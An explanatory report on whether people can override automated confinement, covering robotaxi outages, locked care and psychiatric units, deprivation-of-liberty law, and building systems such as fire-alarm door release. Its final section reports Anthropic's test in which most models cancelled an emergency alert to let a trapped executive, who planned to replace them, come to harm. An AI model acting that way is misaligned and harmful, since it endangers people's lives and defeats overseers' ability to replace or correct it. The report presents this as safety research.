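The check also has to be quick. Waymo says its agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds, which would have left about five of the six minutes. Requests to escape an attack should be answered before less urgent ones, such as reports of a lost phone.

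### When a whole fleet stops

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan, including elevated roads. News reports disagreed about whether the passengers could get out. One of the most detailed accounts comes from Lu Guanggu, a passenger interviewed in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

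| Account | Could the doors open? | Why passengers stayed inside |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic police officer, quoted by Reuters | Yes | Some were afraid of heavy traffic |
| Lu, interviewed by Wang | Yes, in his car | Heavy traffic was passing close by |
| Local media, cited by Reuters | Not stated | "Trapped" for nearly two hours |
| Gioino | Not stated | "Trapped" for up to two hours |
| Some other reports | No | Locked in |

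The accounts from the police officer and Lu are the better evidence, because the officer was dealing with the incident and Lu was in one of the cars. "Trapped" can also fairly describe someone who can open the door but would have to step into fast traffic on an elevated road. Still, two accounts cannot establish what happened in all 100 cars. Some riders may have had a door that did not work, or may have thought so after pulling a handle once.

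Lu's journey, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. He called customer service repeatedly, but nobody answered, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car attributed the problem to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. Apollo Go later offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

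The car eventually pulled off the carriageway, which suggests that its motors, steering and brakes still worked. The cars had lost their connection to the cloud, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said that they should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in active lanes. To do this reliably, a car must be able to reach the roadside using only its own sensors and computer. A passenger's button would not have helped if it sent a request over the same broken connection.

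Staying in the car wasn't safe either. The police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some stopped robotaxis. For half an hour, Lu had no information to help him decide whether to stay in the car or get out.

San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of the city, had caused a different kind of fleet failure. Waymo's cars could still drive, but many were waiting for staff to answer them. In its answers to the regulator, Waymo gave this timeline:

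- From noon, the cars met some dark traffic lights and mostly crossed without trouble.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and the answers became slow.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or send them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of them. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually continued by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, up to about 60 stops. The claim in the Senate analysis that "over a thousand Waymo vehicles" froze probably comes from mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

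The regulator had asked whether the stopped cars had passengers and, if so, how they got out safely. Waymo described the instructions it gives riders but did not say how many had been on board or how many had left. Those figures would be much better evidence of whether the exits worked than a count of stops.

Hiring more remote staff would shorten a backlog of requests but not prevent one. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants working at any time, about half of them in the Philippines. If all 829 cars asked for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people would need about six minutes to answer them all. With one assistant for every five cars, as the bill proposes, 166 people would need two and a half minutes. The backlog would return if cars had to ask again at the next junction.

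Waymo has instead tried to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there need less confirmation, and a sudden rise in requests sets off an alert. These changes should help in another power cut but may not in an earthquake or a network failure, when the cars would need to send different requests or be unable to send any.

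Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that first responders were having to move robotaxis themselves and were "becoming a default roadside assistance". Waymo says it knows of two such cases during the power cut.

The Chinese government reacted more strongly than American regulators, suspending new permits for autonomous driving nationwide a few weeks after the Wuhan outage. Gioino reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The pause limited how many people the next failure could strand, but it did not in itself give passengers a new way to stop or move the cars already in service.

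### What the rules require

California has some of the most detailed rules on robotaxi passengers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. Companies must send the Commission a plan explaining, among other things, how they will:

- make sure that customers can enter and leave the car safely
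- respond to dangers inside and outside the car, such as hostile people
- let passengers contact the company during the ride and give them a "timely and complete response"
- make these measures work for passengers with disabilities.

The list lets the company choose the controls. It does not require a mechanical door handle, a stop button or a maximum time between a rider pressing "Pull over" and the car stopping. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated plan on 14 August 2026, after staff found it complete. In May, staff had asked for more information on how Waymo protects riders during major disruptions, and the company described its response teams and its messages to riders.

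San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December power cut. Commission staff replied that safe operation on the road was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. A passenger's stop control affects both the passenger and other road users, so this division of responsibility makes it easy to neglect.

The California Public Utilities Commission is also revising its wider rules. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published on 4 September, mainly covers administrative matters, including exemptions, suspended permits and airports, and leaves children travelling alone to a later decision. Waymo requires account holders in California to be at least 18 and wants the state to lift its ban on unaccompanied minors. If the state does, the Commission will have to decide which of these controls a ten-year-old should be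 able to use, because a child alone needs to be able to leave a burning car but might also get out at a red light.

Since 1 July 2026, California has also required driverless cars to have a two-way voice device that lets nearby emergency crews talk to a remote operator. SB 1246, a bill that was before the state Senate in May, would require an emergency steering wheel that first responders, tow operators and other trained people could use. Companies would also have to move a car that was blocking the road within five minutes if it could still drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed towing or staff on the spot.

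The bill would not let passengers use the wheel. That is reasonable, because many people take taxis when they are drunk or cannot drive. The five-minute limit would still help passengers, since a car that has to clear the road for an ambulance usually moves its passenger out of traffic too. Supporters include unions, police chiefs and firefighters, while Zoox and several industry groups oppose the bill.

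Texas has also acted after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (June 2026) reported that new regulations would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. In May 2026, no federal law yet covered the safety of driverless cars, and the SELF DRIVE Act was only a draft House bill.

China's new door-handle standard should make it easier to leave a robotaxi, because it requires a visible mechanical handle inside each passenger door. A similar rule could set a time limit for stopping and require tests with the main driving software switched off. It is harder to write a rule for driving away from an attack, but a regulator could at least require companies to report how long passengers under attack wait before the car moves or the police arrive.

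## Locked care units and automated monitoring

Residents of a locked dementia unit usually cannot open the exit door, whereas robotaxi passengers can usually open theirs once the car has stopped. Building codes allow this kind of locking, called controlled egress. An electric lock keeps the door shut until staff or, in many units, the fire alarm releases it. Because residents have no override of their own, the law in England and Wales gives some of them a way to challenge their confinement, but a court ruling in June 2026 reduced the number of people the law covers.

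### Which units may lock people in

The International Building Code (IBC) allows controlled egress only in hospitals, nursing homes, assisted living and similar institutions, and only where patients' "clinical needs" require containment. iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026) gives memory care, maternity and children's units as typical examples. The building must have sprinklers or automatic smoke detection. The 2024 edition of the code sets these main conditions:

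1. The door unlocks when the sprinklers or smoke detectors activate.
2. It unlocks when the lock loses power.
3. A switch at a nursing station, fire command centre or other approved place unlocks it by cutting the power directly.
4. Nobody has to pass through more than one such door to reach an exit.
5. The building's approved emergency plan explains how to unlock the doors.
6. All clinical staff have the keys, codes or other means to unlock them.

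The first four conditions do not apply to a "psychiatric or cognitive treatment area" whose function includes containment. If a dementia unit counts as one, its doors may stay locked during a fire alarm or a power cut, and everyone inside depends on staff to let them out. The exception probably exists because a false alarm could otherwise release a suicidal patient into the street.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a clinical need. According to Health Facilities Management's *Codes & Standards*, the code body's healthcare committee supported an improved definition for the 2027 codes. NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) reported the final votes on those codes in August.

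Washington State has changed the model text in two useful ways. The Washington Administrative Code's *Doors, gates and turnstiles* applies the exception to psychiatric areas but not cognitive ones, so a locked dementia unit in the state must open in a fire. The unit must also have a keypad or similar system that lets visitors, staff and "appropriate residents" out, with instructions posted within 6 feet of the door. The keypad gives residents a conditional override, but it is a crude test of who can leave safely, because it may stop a resident who has sound judgement but poor eyesight and let out one who remembers numbers but gets lost outside.

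A separate Washington rule for some assisted living and residential treatment facilities allows a lock when "one or more patients" need it. One resident's needs can therefore justify locking the door for everyone, though the keypad requirement applies there too.

NFPA 101 divides the units differently. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Door locking requirements in NFPA 101* explains the 2012 edition, which the US Medicare programme still requires healthcare buildings to follow:

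| Unit | Automatic release under the 2024 IBC | Automatic release under NFPA 101 (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | Not required | Not required |
| Dementia | Not required if it is a cognitive treatment area | Not required |
| Maternity, with a system to prevent child abduction | Not required | Required |
| Children's | Required | Required |

Staff must be able to unlock the doors in all of these units. In psychiatric and dementia units, they must be able to do so readily at all times, according to *Means of Egress*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. NFPA 101 allows them to use keys they always carry, a remote control or another reliable method, such as a card reader. Locksmith Ledger's *Model Code Comparison* adds that in new buildings the remote control must be inside the locked area. A nurse with the patients can then open the door without calling someone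 elsewhere in the building.

### Do locked psychiatric wards prevent suicide?

Hospitals lock psychiatric wards mainly to stop patients from leaving and harming themselves. Hunt, Windfuhr and colleagues (2010) counted 1,851 suicides by psychiatric inpatients in England and Wales between 1997 and 2006 in *Suicide amongst psychiatric in-patients who abscond from the ward*. Of these, 469 happened after the patient had absconded (left without permission), 559 happened on the ward, and 823 happened off the ward without the patient having absconded. A perfect lock on the ward door could have directly prevented only about a quarter of the deaths.

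*Suicide risk and absconding in psychiatric hospitals* (Huber, Schneeberger and colleagues, 2016), the largest comparison of locked and open hospitals, covered 349,574 admissions to 21 German hospitals between 1998 and 2012. Four of the hospitals had no locked wards, 16 had them and one changed its policy, according to *Locked wards vs open wards* (2016), a blog post about the study by The Mental Elf. All the hospitals had to accept patients at risk of self-harm, so the open ones could not send the most difficult patients elsewhere.

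The researchers matched 72,869 pairs of admissions with similar recorded characteristics, one from each kind of hospital. They also compared open wards with locked wards. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common with open doors, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval:

| Outcome | Open hospitals against hospitals with locked wards | Open wards against locked wards |
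|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 1.33 (0.80 to 2.11) | 0.82 (0.38 to 1.77) |
| Suicide attempt | 1.06 (0.79 to 1.41) | 0.66 (0.50 to 0.86) |
| Absconding and returning | 1.29 (0.87 to 1.93) | 0.63 (0.52 to 0.76) |
| Absconding without returning | 1.09 (0.72 to 1.66) | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.93) |

The second column, which seems to show that open doors reduce absconding, is less reliable than the first. Staff decide who goes on a locked ward and tend to choose the patients they are most worried about. In *Patient-related characteristics or local tradition*, a study of 230,684 psychiatric admissions, 25.3% of patients on locked wards had schizophrenia or a related disorder, compared with 15.3% on open wards. Matching can correct for a recorded diagnosis, but not for unrecorded factors, such as how often a patient had talked about leaving.

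Comparing whole hospitals avoids much of this problem, and the results are less favourable to open doors. All four odds ratios are slightly above 1, though none of the differences is statistically significant. The suicide result is compatible with odds anywhere from 20% lower to more than twice as high in open hospitals. Huber and colleagues conclude that locked doors "might not be able to prevent suicide and absconding", which is fair if read as a tentative conclusion.

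The study also included very few open hospitals, so their results may reflect better staffing or a different local culture. The Council of Europe's *Open Door Policy* notes that Pollmächer and Steinert also accused the study of arbitrarily classifying hospitals as open. Huber and colleagues reject this. If some "open" hospitals sometimes locked their doors, the study would tend to underestimate any effect of locking, good or bad.

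Alan Simpson, a professor of mental health nursing, commented on The Mental Elf that research at City University in London had found that locked doors reduce absconding slightly. It also found that open doors made staff anxious and watchful, and that many patients disliked anything that made the hospital feel like a prison. Another reader described agreeing to a voluntary admission under threat of detention. Staff repeatedly refused to unlock the door for a walk, so the reader went home the next day, ending their treatment. Counts of absconding would not include this patient.

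### The Oslo trial

A randomised trial can prevent staff from choosing which patients go behind the locked door. In 2024, Indregard, Nussle and colleagues published the first such trial to measure coercion, *Open-door policy versus treatment-as-usual in urban psychiatric inpatient wards*. It covered five acute wards of ten beds each at Lovisenberg Diaconal Hospital in Oslo. The researchers drew lots to choose two wards that would open their doors, then randomly assigned 556 patients between those two and the three that stayed locked. About three-quarters of the patients were in hospital involuntarily. An ethics committee waived consent so that the trial could include people too ill or unwilling to sign up.

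The trial mainly tested whether open doors would lead staff to use more force in other ways, such as medication against a patient's will, seclusion or restraint. Staff used at least one of these measures in 26.5% of stays on the open wards and 33.4% on the locked ones. The researchers had decided in advance to treat open doors as no worse if the rate was at most 15 percentage points higher than on locked wards. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 14.5 points lower to 0.7 points higher, well within that limit, but the trial did not show that open doors reduced the use of these measures. There were 0.15 reported incidents of violence against staff per stay on the open wards and 0.18 on the locked ones.

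Patients on the open wards also reported less coercion, scoring it at 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.8 on the locked wards. Only about 30% of patients answered the questionnaire.

The trial is good evidence that a hospital can open its doors without using more force, but it leaves three large gaps:

- **Absconding.** The researchers had planned to measure it, but extra work during the pandemic meant that staff could not record it reliably. A door affects this outcome more directly than any other.
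- **Suicide.** Nobody in the trial died by suicide, but the trial was too small to tell us much. Zero deaths among 245 patients on open wards is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, which would be very high.
- **Nights.** The doors were due to be open from 9 am to 9 pm, and were actually open for 73% of that time, or just under nine hours a day.

The open wards also made changes besides unlocking their doors. Staff prepared for about nine months, peer-support workers joined each ward, and every morning staff assessed the risk to each patient before unlocking. Patients were still expected to talk to staff before going out. A hospital that unlocked its doors without these measures might get worse results. The trial excluded 94 of the 650 patients assessed because they were in criminal custody, serving a sentence or persistently violent.

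Krückl, Moeller and colleagues (2023) also found much lower odds of coercive measures on open wards in *The association between the admission to wards with open- vs. closed-door policy*, a study of 22,172 stays in a Swiss university hospital, though they did not assign patients at random. But staff in an open-door unit in Spain still mechanically restrained 14.8% of involuntary patients, according to *Prevalence and Predictors of Mechanical Restraint in Involuntary Patients*.

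### Dementia units are different

The Oslo results provide very little evidence about dementia. Only 17 of the 556 patients, about 3%, had a main diagnosis in the group of organic disorders that includes dementia. A typical patient in the trial stayed two or three weeks and could discuss a plan for going out, whereas someone with dementia may live in a locked unit for years and may forget the plan before reaching the door.

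The case for locking these units is mostly about obvious dangers such as traffic, cold and getting lost. AHCA/NCAL's *Door Locking Arrangements for Nursing Homes* (2021), guidance from an American care-home association, says the NFPA rule on clinical needs is meant to address growing concern that residents with dementia will leave and get hurt. Unlike a suicidal patient, a resident who walks out in slippers in January may not want to come to harm and may not know she is in danger.

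The harms of locking are easier to overlook because they build up slowly. A resident who wants to go home may stand at the door every evening, pulling the handle and crying. Someone who used to walk a mile a day may walk only up and down a corridor, and the loss of strength makes a later fall more likely. The number of falls over a short period is a poor measure of a unit's success, because residents who spend all day in chairs may fall less often.

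Suppose a unit with 40 residents keeps its door locked for five years and prevents one death outdoors. The residents have spent a combined 200 years confined to save one life. Many families would accept that, and so might many residents if asked beforehand. But if only four residents would have been in danger outside, the home could have saved the same life by restricting only those four, for a combined 20 years. A fenced garden would also help everyone, since residents could go outdoors whenever they liked without reaching the road.

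### A legal safeguard in place of a handle

Fire codes cover how people get out in an emergency, but not whether it is right to keep someone in at other times. In the UK, Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights governs that question. Nobody may be deprived of liberty except through a legal procedure, and anyone detained can have a court decide quickly whether the detention is lawful.

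For adults in care homes and hospitals in England and Wales who cannot make the decision themselves, the usual procedure is the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. It works roughly as follows:

1. The home or hospital asks the local authority to authorise the confinement.
2. Assessors see the person and consider, among other things, whether the confinement is in their best interests. An authorisation can last for up to a year.
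3. The person gets a representative, often a relative, who stays in touch with them and can ask for a review. An independent advocate may also help.
4. The person or the representative can challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection.

This is a kind of override, but it is too slow to help anyone in a fire, and other people have to operate most of it. It is meant to ensure that someone outside the home regularly asks whether the door should be locked for this particular person.

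Who gets these safeguards depends on what counts as a deprivation of liberty. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court set out an "acid test" for this. People who lacked the mental capacity to agree to their living arrangements were deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave, even if they seemed happy. A locked dementia unit would usually meet this test.

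On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled that decision in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), holding that no single test is enough. Assessors must look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of any restriction. People who lack legal capacity can still give "valid consent" if they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can show whether they are happy with them. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt.

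Suppose two people live behind the same keypad door. One, a woman, knows she lives in a care home, says she likes it and never tries to leave. Before June 2026 the home would have needed an authorisation for her, and now it probably does not. The other, a man, tries the door every evening. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) lists attempts to leave as a form of objection. Objection points towards a deprivation of liberty, so he should keep his safeguards.

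The court's main reason was that the European Court of Human Rights had never used the acid test. The department expects the change to lead to far fewer authorisations in the long term, which could give assessors more time for people like the man who tries the door. The new approach also gives weight to what people with dementia say about their own lives, whereas the old one treated their contentment as legally irrelevant.

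Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their concern is understandable. A resident may seem content because she is sedated, frightened or anxious not to be a burden, and the department's guidance warns staff about all three. But if the home decides that she has consented, it may never ask for the outside assessment that could show it was wrong. 39 Essex Chambers, a group of barristers, points out that the ruling itself cannot be appealed to the European court because it did not decide any individual's rights.

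### Tags, cameras and robots

The simplest wander alarm is a sensor that sounds when someone opens a door. It alerts staff but does not stop the resident from leaving. Other systems can lock the door. The resident wears a small radio tag, which an antenna near the exit detects. If the tag belongs to someone on the list of people who should not leave alone, a controller locks the door before the resident reaches it. The door opens normally for everyone else.

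Hospitals use similar tags to prevent baby abductions. Consulting-Specifying Engineer describes systems that temporarily lock or hold an exit when someone comes within range, and warns that designers have to reconcile them with the need for a safe way out. For instance, a visitor standing next to a tagged resident will also find the door locked.

Tags could still make a care home much freer. If three of 20 residents would be in danger outside, an ordinary lock confines all 20, while a tag system mostly confines those three. The risk is that tagging is so easy that homes tag more and more residents. A home that would hesitate to lock its front door might tag a fourth resident after one worrying evening and never remove the tag.

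Camera and sensor systems can also estimate what a person is doing. Some mental health wards in England have used Oxevision, which monitors bedrooms with an infrared-sensitive camera, estimates patients' pulse and breathing rates, and alerts staff to certain kinds of activity. Other products are designed to detect when a resident falls or gets out of bed. The Supreme Court named electronic monitoring among the measures that could be "overused, misused or abused", in a passage of its ruling reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026).

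The best use of such monitoring might be to let units keep their doors unlocked. If staff knew within seconds that a particular resident was heading for the exit, they could go and walk with her. The German study and the Oslo trial compared door policies and did not test this, so they cannot show whether a good monitor would prevent as many injuries as a lock.

An automatic lock also creates a problem for the new legal test. The man who tries the handle every evening is showing staff that he objects. If a tag locks the door silently as he approaches, he may give up after a few days, and staff who never saw him try may conclude that he is content. The system could preserve this evidence by recording each time it locks the door as he approaches. His representative should get that record automatically, because a home that wants to avoid an assessment has little reason to look for it.

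Robots in care homes mostly carry things or keep residents company. A robot that walked beside a resident and suggested a cup of tea would be no more restrictive than a care assistant doing the same. If it stood in the doorway, it would in effect be a lock and should have to meet the same conditions. A two-legged robot would be poorly suited to this, since it might collapse in a power cut and block the exit when an electric lock would release.

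### Can the software decide by itself?

The International Code Council describes controlled egress as an exit "controlled by another individual, such as staff". The code's conditions mostly cover who or what can unlock the door, with little about who decides to lock it, which made sense when only nurses and doctors could make that decision.

A tag system carries out a decision that people have already made about a named resident. Others can ask those people for their reasons, and a court can overrule them. An AI system might instead pick out a new person to hold. Suppose a camera detects a woman in a coat walking towards the exit of a rehabilitation ward at 3 am, and the software estimates a 90% chance that she is confused. She is recovering from a hip operation and wants a cigarette, and no clinician has ever thought she needed containment. If the software locks the door, it confines an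 adult without anyone having judged that she should be confined.

Errors like this would be common even with accurate software, because most people who walk past a door at night are not trying to leave. Suppose a unit has 400 such movements a night and one is a dangerous attempt to get out. If the software wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it raises about eight false alarms a night for one real attempt. Each false alarm sends a nurse down the corridor unnecessarily if the system only calls staff, but shuts residents and visitors in if it locks the door.

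The software should be free to alert staff and to unlock doors in a fire, but it should keep a door locked only against people whom a clinician has already judged to need it. Under this rule, a patient may reach the road in two minutes when a nurse may take four to arrive. Some of these buildings may use delayed-egress locks, which give staff another 15 seconds before the door opens. That will sometimes be too short, and a confused patient whom nobody had identified as at risk will be hurt. But a ward that often has such patients can assess people when they arrive, which is better than leaving the decision to a camera.

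### Opening the door at night

Once a door is locked, it is important that someone can open it quickly. The Oslo wards had one staff member for every one or two patients during the day and evening, and one for every three or four at night. A full ward of ten patients would therefore have about three staff at night, and many care homes have far fewer staff per resident.

Suppose two care assistants look after 30 residents with dementia. One is helping a resident in the bathroom and cannot safely leave her. The other is at the far end of the building when a fire starts. If the exit stays locked during the alarm, the second assistant has to wake residents, guide them and unlock the door. An automatic release would let out anyone who can find the exit and save the assistant a trip to unlock it, but residents who cannot find it would still need help.

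A false alarm could let a confused resident out into a freezing car park. A tag or camera is very useful here because it can show staff who has gone through the open door, which is a better reason to buy the technology than keeping the door shut.

Staff on duty must also be able to open the lock. Consulting-Specifying Engineer advises homes to decide in advance who needs keys or cards, including cleaners, maintenance workers and visiting doctors who might be inside during an evacuation. Some inspectors want staff to be able to pick out the key in a pocket or in the dark. An agency nurse on her first night may not have the key or the code.

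The staff override can fail along with the lock. Where the IBC's exception applies, a unit may omit the switch that directly cuts the lock's power. The unit must still give clinical staff the keys, codes or other means to open the door, but a code or card may work through the same controller that is holding the door shut. If that controller crashes without losing power, the card reader could stop working while the magnet keeps holding, a common-cause failure that would confine staff as well as patients. A key switch wired directly into the lock's power supply would avoid this, provided that everyone on the night shift carries the key.

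## Buildings run by software and AI agents

In a care unit, software can confine people mainly by locking the doors. In an office tower, it may also control the ventilation, heating and lighting.

### How a building is controlled

Most large modern buildings have three control systems:

- The building management system runs heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting. Sensors report conditions in each room, and small local controllers adjust valves and fans to match settings from a central program.
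- The access control system decides which badges open which doors.
- The fire alarm system has its own panel, detectors and batteries. It can command the other two, for instance by stopping fans that would spread smoke and unlocking doors.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, counts building automation and door access as "operational technology", meaning computer systems that act on the physical world. NIST warns that the risk of a cyberattack rises significantly as owners connect these systems to company networks and the cloud.

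The fire panel does not have to unlock every door. According to *UFC 4-021-02NF*, US military design guidance, a door whose hardware always lets people out needs no link to the fire alarm, but one with a magnetic lock does. The release works as follows:

1. A detector senses smoke and the panel goes into alarm.
2. The panel signals a relay, an electrically operated switch near the lock's power supply. It constantly checks the wire to the relay, so a break shows up as a fault before there is a fire.
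3. The relay cuts the current and the magnet lets go. This must happen no later than the alarm sounds in that area, as Security Sales & Integration's *Keeping Electric Locks Powered Up* explains.

The US fire alarm code, NFPA 72, has required the relay to be within 3 feet of the circuit it controls, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. The 2025 edition allows 20 feet if metal protects the wires, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* (2025).

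In a fire, a door may need to latch as well as unlock. Access control can hold a fire door's latch back all day so that people can push straight through. iDigHardware says the fire alarm should make the latch spring out again, because an unlatched door may not stay closed against the fire. People can still leave by pressing the bar.

The fire panel's backup batteries could also trap people if they kept the locks powered in a blackout. According to iDigHardware (2010), the 2010 edition of NFPA 72 barred this unless the exits unlocked within 10 minutes of the mains failing. The rule exempted locks that have their own power supply and unlock when that supply fails.

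### Why the fire system stands apart

GSA's *Fire Alarm Systems*, part of the 2005 standard for US federal buildings, required fire alarms to work independently. It allowed them to be integrated with mass notification, but not with building automation, energy management or security systems. *UFC 3-600-01*, a fire protection standard for US military buildings, let other systems connect to the fire alarm only for monitoring.

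Owners have good reasons to want fire alarms linked more closely with other building systems. A shared system could show firefighters which rooms are hot and which are occupied. Bushby (2001), in *Fire Alarm Systems With Building Automation and Control Systems*, argued that new additions to BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, made it well suited to linking these systems. He also warned that keeping the fire alarm reliable would take good design and testing as well as a standard.

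The panel might send its alarm to an AI agent, which checks the cameras and then decides whether to unlock the doors. The panel can detect a broken wire, but not that a working program is about to make a bad decision. The agent may also answer too slowly for the doors to open by the time the siren starts, and a fire that burns through a network cable could cut it off.

Even an agent with better judgement could dismiss a real fire after a long record of false alarms, as with the smoke at Clapham Common. If a building had 50 alarms in ten years and only one was a real fire, an agent that always kept the doors locked would be right 98% of the time but would trap people in that fire. A relay would open the doors for every alarm. The agent can still receive a copy of the alarm and tell firefighters where people are, which provides most of the benefit of integration without giving it control of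 the locks.

### Gas and cold

Some server rooms have a "total flooding" system, which fills the room with a gas such as carbon dioxide to put out a fire without soaking the equipment. The gas can suffocate anyone inside. OSHA's *Fixed Extinguishing Systems*, which sets the US workplace rules, covers carbon dioxide systems designed to reach a concentration of 4% or more. In these systems, a fire detector must trigger a distinctive alarm before the gas is released, early enough for people to leave safely. Once the discharge begins, the gas must reach its design concentration within 30 seconds, or 10 seconds for halon, an older gas. Nearly all the time for escape is therefore between the alarm and the discharge.

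For one type of halon, OSHA ties the permitted concentration directly to how fast people can get out:

| Time needed to leave the area | Highest concentration of Halon 1301 |
|---|---|
| More than 1 minute | 7% |
| 30 seconds to 1 minute | 10% |
| Less than 30 seconds | Above 10%, but only where employees do not normally work |

Under these limits, a 9% system is acceptable in a room that takes 50 seconds to leave. If a new row of cabinets lengthens the walk to 70 seconds, the system no longer meets them, even though the gas is unchanged. Software that tracks a building's floor plans could flag such a change.

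Employers must also post warning signs, warn people while the air remains dangerous after a discharge, and provide protective equipment for rescuing anyone trapped.

Two other safeguards give people direct control over the gas. An abort switch typically delays the discharge for as long as someone holds it down. This helps when someone can see that the alarm is false or that a colleague is still inside, but the person holding the switch must stay near a possible fire, and the switch doesn't help someone who has collapsed. The other safeguard is a lockout valve in the gas pipe, which workers close by hand before starting a job in the room. The closed valve keeps the gas out regardless of any signal from the detectors or software, but the gas can't protect the room from fire until someone reopens it. OSHA's listed requirements for these systems don't include either device, although OSHA refers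 employers to separate fire standards for each type of gas.

The danger in a walk-in freezer builds up more slowly, but a worker in light clothes who cannot get out may still die of cold. Under OSHA's general rule on exit routes, a worker must be able to open the freezer door from inside without a key. Many freezers have a knob or plunger that frees the latch even when someone has padlocked the door from outside. Software might keep the door shut to save energy or protect the food, but it should have no connection to that release.

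### When the software fails

Some stories about smart buildings trapping people are really about people who could not get in. In January 2017, hackers disabled the key-card system at the Seehotel Jägerwirt in Austria. The manager explained that the hotel could not make new cards but guests could still leave, although some headlines claimed they were locked in their rooms. That August, the American company LockState sent the wrong update to about 500 smart locks, many of them on holiday rentals. The keypads stopped working, but a physical key still opened the doors.

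In October 2021, a network fault took Facebook offline for about six hours, and some employees found that their badges no longer opened office doors. Physical security also slowed the engineers who went to the data centres to repair the fault. Nobody was locked in, but a lockout can be dangerous if it keeps out the person who can fix the problem.

Failures in automated heating controls have left people without heat at home. In January 2016, a faulty update from the month before drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats, and their owners woke up in cold houses. Later that year, an attack flooded the computers that controlled the heating in two apartment blocks in Lappeenranta, Finland, with internet traffic. The computers kept restarting, and the heating stayed off.

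A company can also withdraw its service from one person. In May 2023, Amazon suspended a Maryland customer's account for about a week after a delivery driver reported hearing a racist remark from the customer's doorbell. The customer lost voice control of much of his smart home, but he could still get in and run his lights because he had set up alternatives.

These cases are too few to show how often such failures happen, but they fit the way builders have designed doors and heating. A door usually has an inside handle that works without the lock's software, so a fault tends to affect people trying to enter. Many heating systems have no such backup. A mechanical thermostat wired to turn the heating on below 12°C, regardless of the main controller, would have kept the homes in Finland habitable as long as the boiler or district heating still worked.

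### What AI does in buildings today

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation in a building. Almost half were about computer simulations of buildings. The reviewers judged that none of the uses was ready for industry, though three were close.

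Other kinds of learning and optimising controllers are more common for fast adjustments to equipment. The review recommends trying language models in supporting roles, such as answering operators' questions from equipment manuals or tidying up sensor names. The naming task matters because a building may have thousands of sensors and controls with cryptic names that differ between manufacturers. An agent that confuses two of them could cool a storeroom while the server room next door overheats.

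Results from one test may not carry over to other equipment. One fine-tuned model diagnosed faults in air-handling units with nearly 100% accuracy, but researchers had to train it separately for other equipment. A system of several cooperating agents gave different recommendations when researchers ran it again. Language models have improved since many of these studies, but long trials in occupied buildings are still lacking.

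In Office-in-the-Loop, one of the few field trials, a model set the temperature in a real office using overhead heat maps, sensor readings and comments from the people working there. Those comments were only requests, because the model still controlled the temperature. A worker who was too hot would have an override only if they could change the temperature regardless of the model's setting. Operators face a similar problem, and the review lists their inability to understand or override opaque controllers as one of three main barriers to using such controllers.

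Government advice is cautious too. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies published with partners in December 2025, says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies wrote it for critical infrastructure, but an office's doors and ventilation are also operational technology. They want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control, and operators to be able to switch AI features off. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it, which would leave manual controls of little use.

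### A simulated emergency in a server room

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether models working as office agents would harm people to protect their goals. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a fictional executive is trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen. An automatic alert will bring emergency services unless the model uses its power to cancel alerts, which is intended for drills and false alarms. The model has information that the executive plans to replace it with one that has different goals.

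Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times on each of ten models. Seven cancelled the alert in more than half of their runs, and the highest rate was 94%. Anthropic had excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts when it had no conflict with the executive, so confusion probably doesn't explain the results. But Anthropic calls the set-up "extremely contrived" and says nobody should give a model such a role. It knew of no real case of a model deliberately turning against its operator in this way.

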